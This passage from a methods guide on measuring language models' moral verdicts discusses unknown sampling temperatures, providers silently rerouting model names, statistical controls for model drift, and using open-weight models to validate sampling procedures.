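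Unknown settings matter most in comparisons between models. Two models with identical logits would appear to differ in firmness if their providers sampled at different temperatures. In reasoning models, temperature also affects the reasoning written before the answer, so rescaling the final log-odds would not undo the effect. A study can still describe how often users of the service would receive each verdict if they use the same settings as the study.

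### Models that change behind a fixed name

Sampling hundreds of replies takes time, and the model may change in the meantime. On 8 October 2026, Google began routing Gemini API requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google announced the change in its list of updates, but programs using the old names kept running and received replies from a different model. In mid-November, the release notes for Google's cloud platform still listed all four as separate models. A study therefore has to name the service as well as the model.

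Providers intend some model names to point to different models over time. Google's "gemini-flash-latest" pointed to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash from January 2026 and switched to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. OpenAI's *Model guidance* explains that the name "gpt-5.6" leads to GPT-5.6 Sol. A researcher should use the most specific name available, but even that may not keep the results stable, since the GPT-4o replies in Himmelreich's study changed within nine days under a single dated version.

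A researcher can limit the damage by alternating original and swapped prompts throughout the study, which spreads the effect of any model change evenly over both. If a study instead sent all its original prompts before 8 October and all the swapped ones afterwards, any difference between Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash would look like position bias. Scherrer and colleagues recorded the times of their requests because a provider could have changed a model during the survey.

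Another safeguard is to run the same few control dilemmas at the beginning and end of the study, with a large sample of replies to each. If the verdict probability fell from 0.80 to 0.70, two samples of 100 replies would differ by only 1.6 standard errors on average, which could easily be chance. With 400 replies in each sample, the average difference would be 3.3 standard errors.

### Using an open-weight model instead

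Open-weight models avoid all these problems. They give the complete table of probabilities, the researcher controls the temperature, and the downloaded file never changes.

But even an open-weight model with equally good benchmark scores can't substitute for a closed one on moral questions. Benchmarks mostly reward correct answers, so good models converge on them. Two such models can still disagree about whether a doctor should warn a patient's partner, because their verdicts depend partly on what their developers chose to reward in training. Their biases can also differ, as in Huang's yes/no results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, so a correction estimated on an open-weight model could shift a closed model's verdict in the wrong direction.

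Models from the same developer may also give different verdicts. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models but not Gemini, and because these are different models, a verdict read from Gemma 4 does not establish what Gemini's would be.

Open-weight models are more useful for testing the method. A researcher can run the complete sampling procedure on one, with the same prompts and classification rules, and compare the share of replies recommending each action with the probabilities from the logits. If the verdict probability for warning the partner is 0.80 but only 65 of 100 valid replies recommend it, the gap is almost four standard errors. The likely causes are a fault in the classification, an unexpected sampling setting, or replies that open with one letter and argue for the other action. The researcher can correct the first two before paying for replies from a closed-weight model,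 and can reduce the third by changing the prompt.
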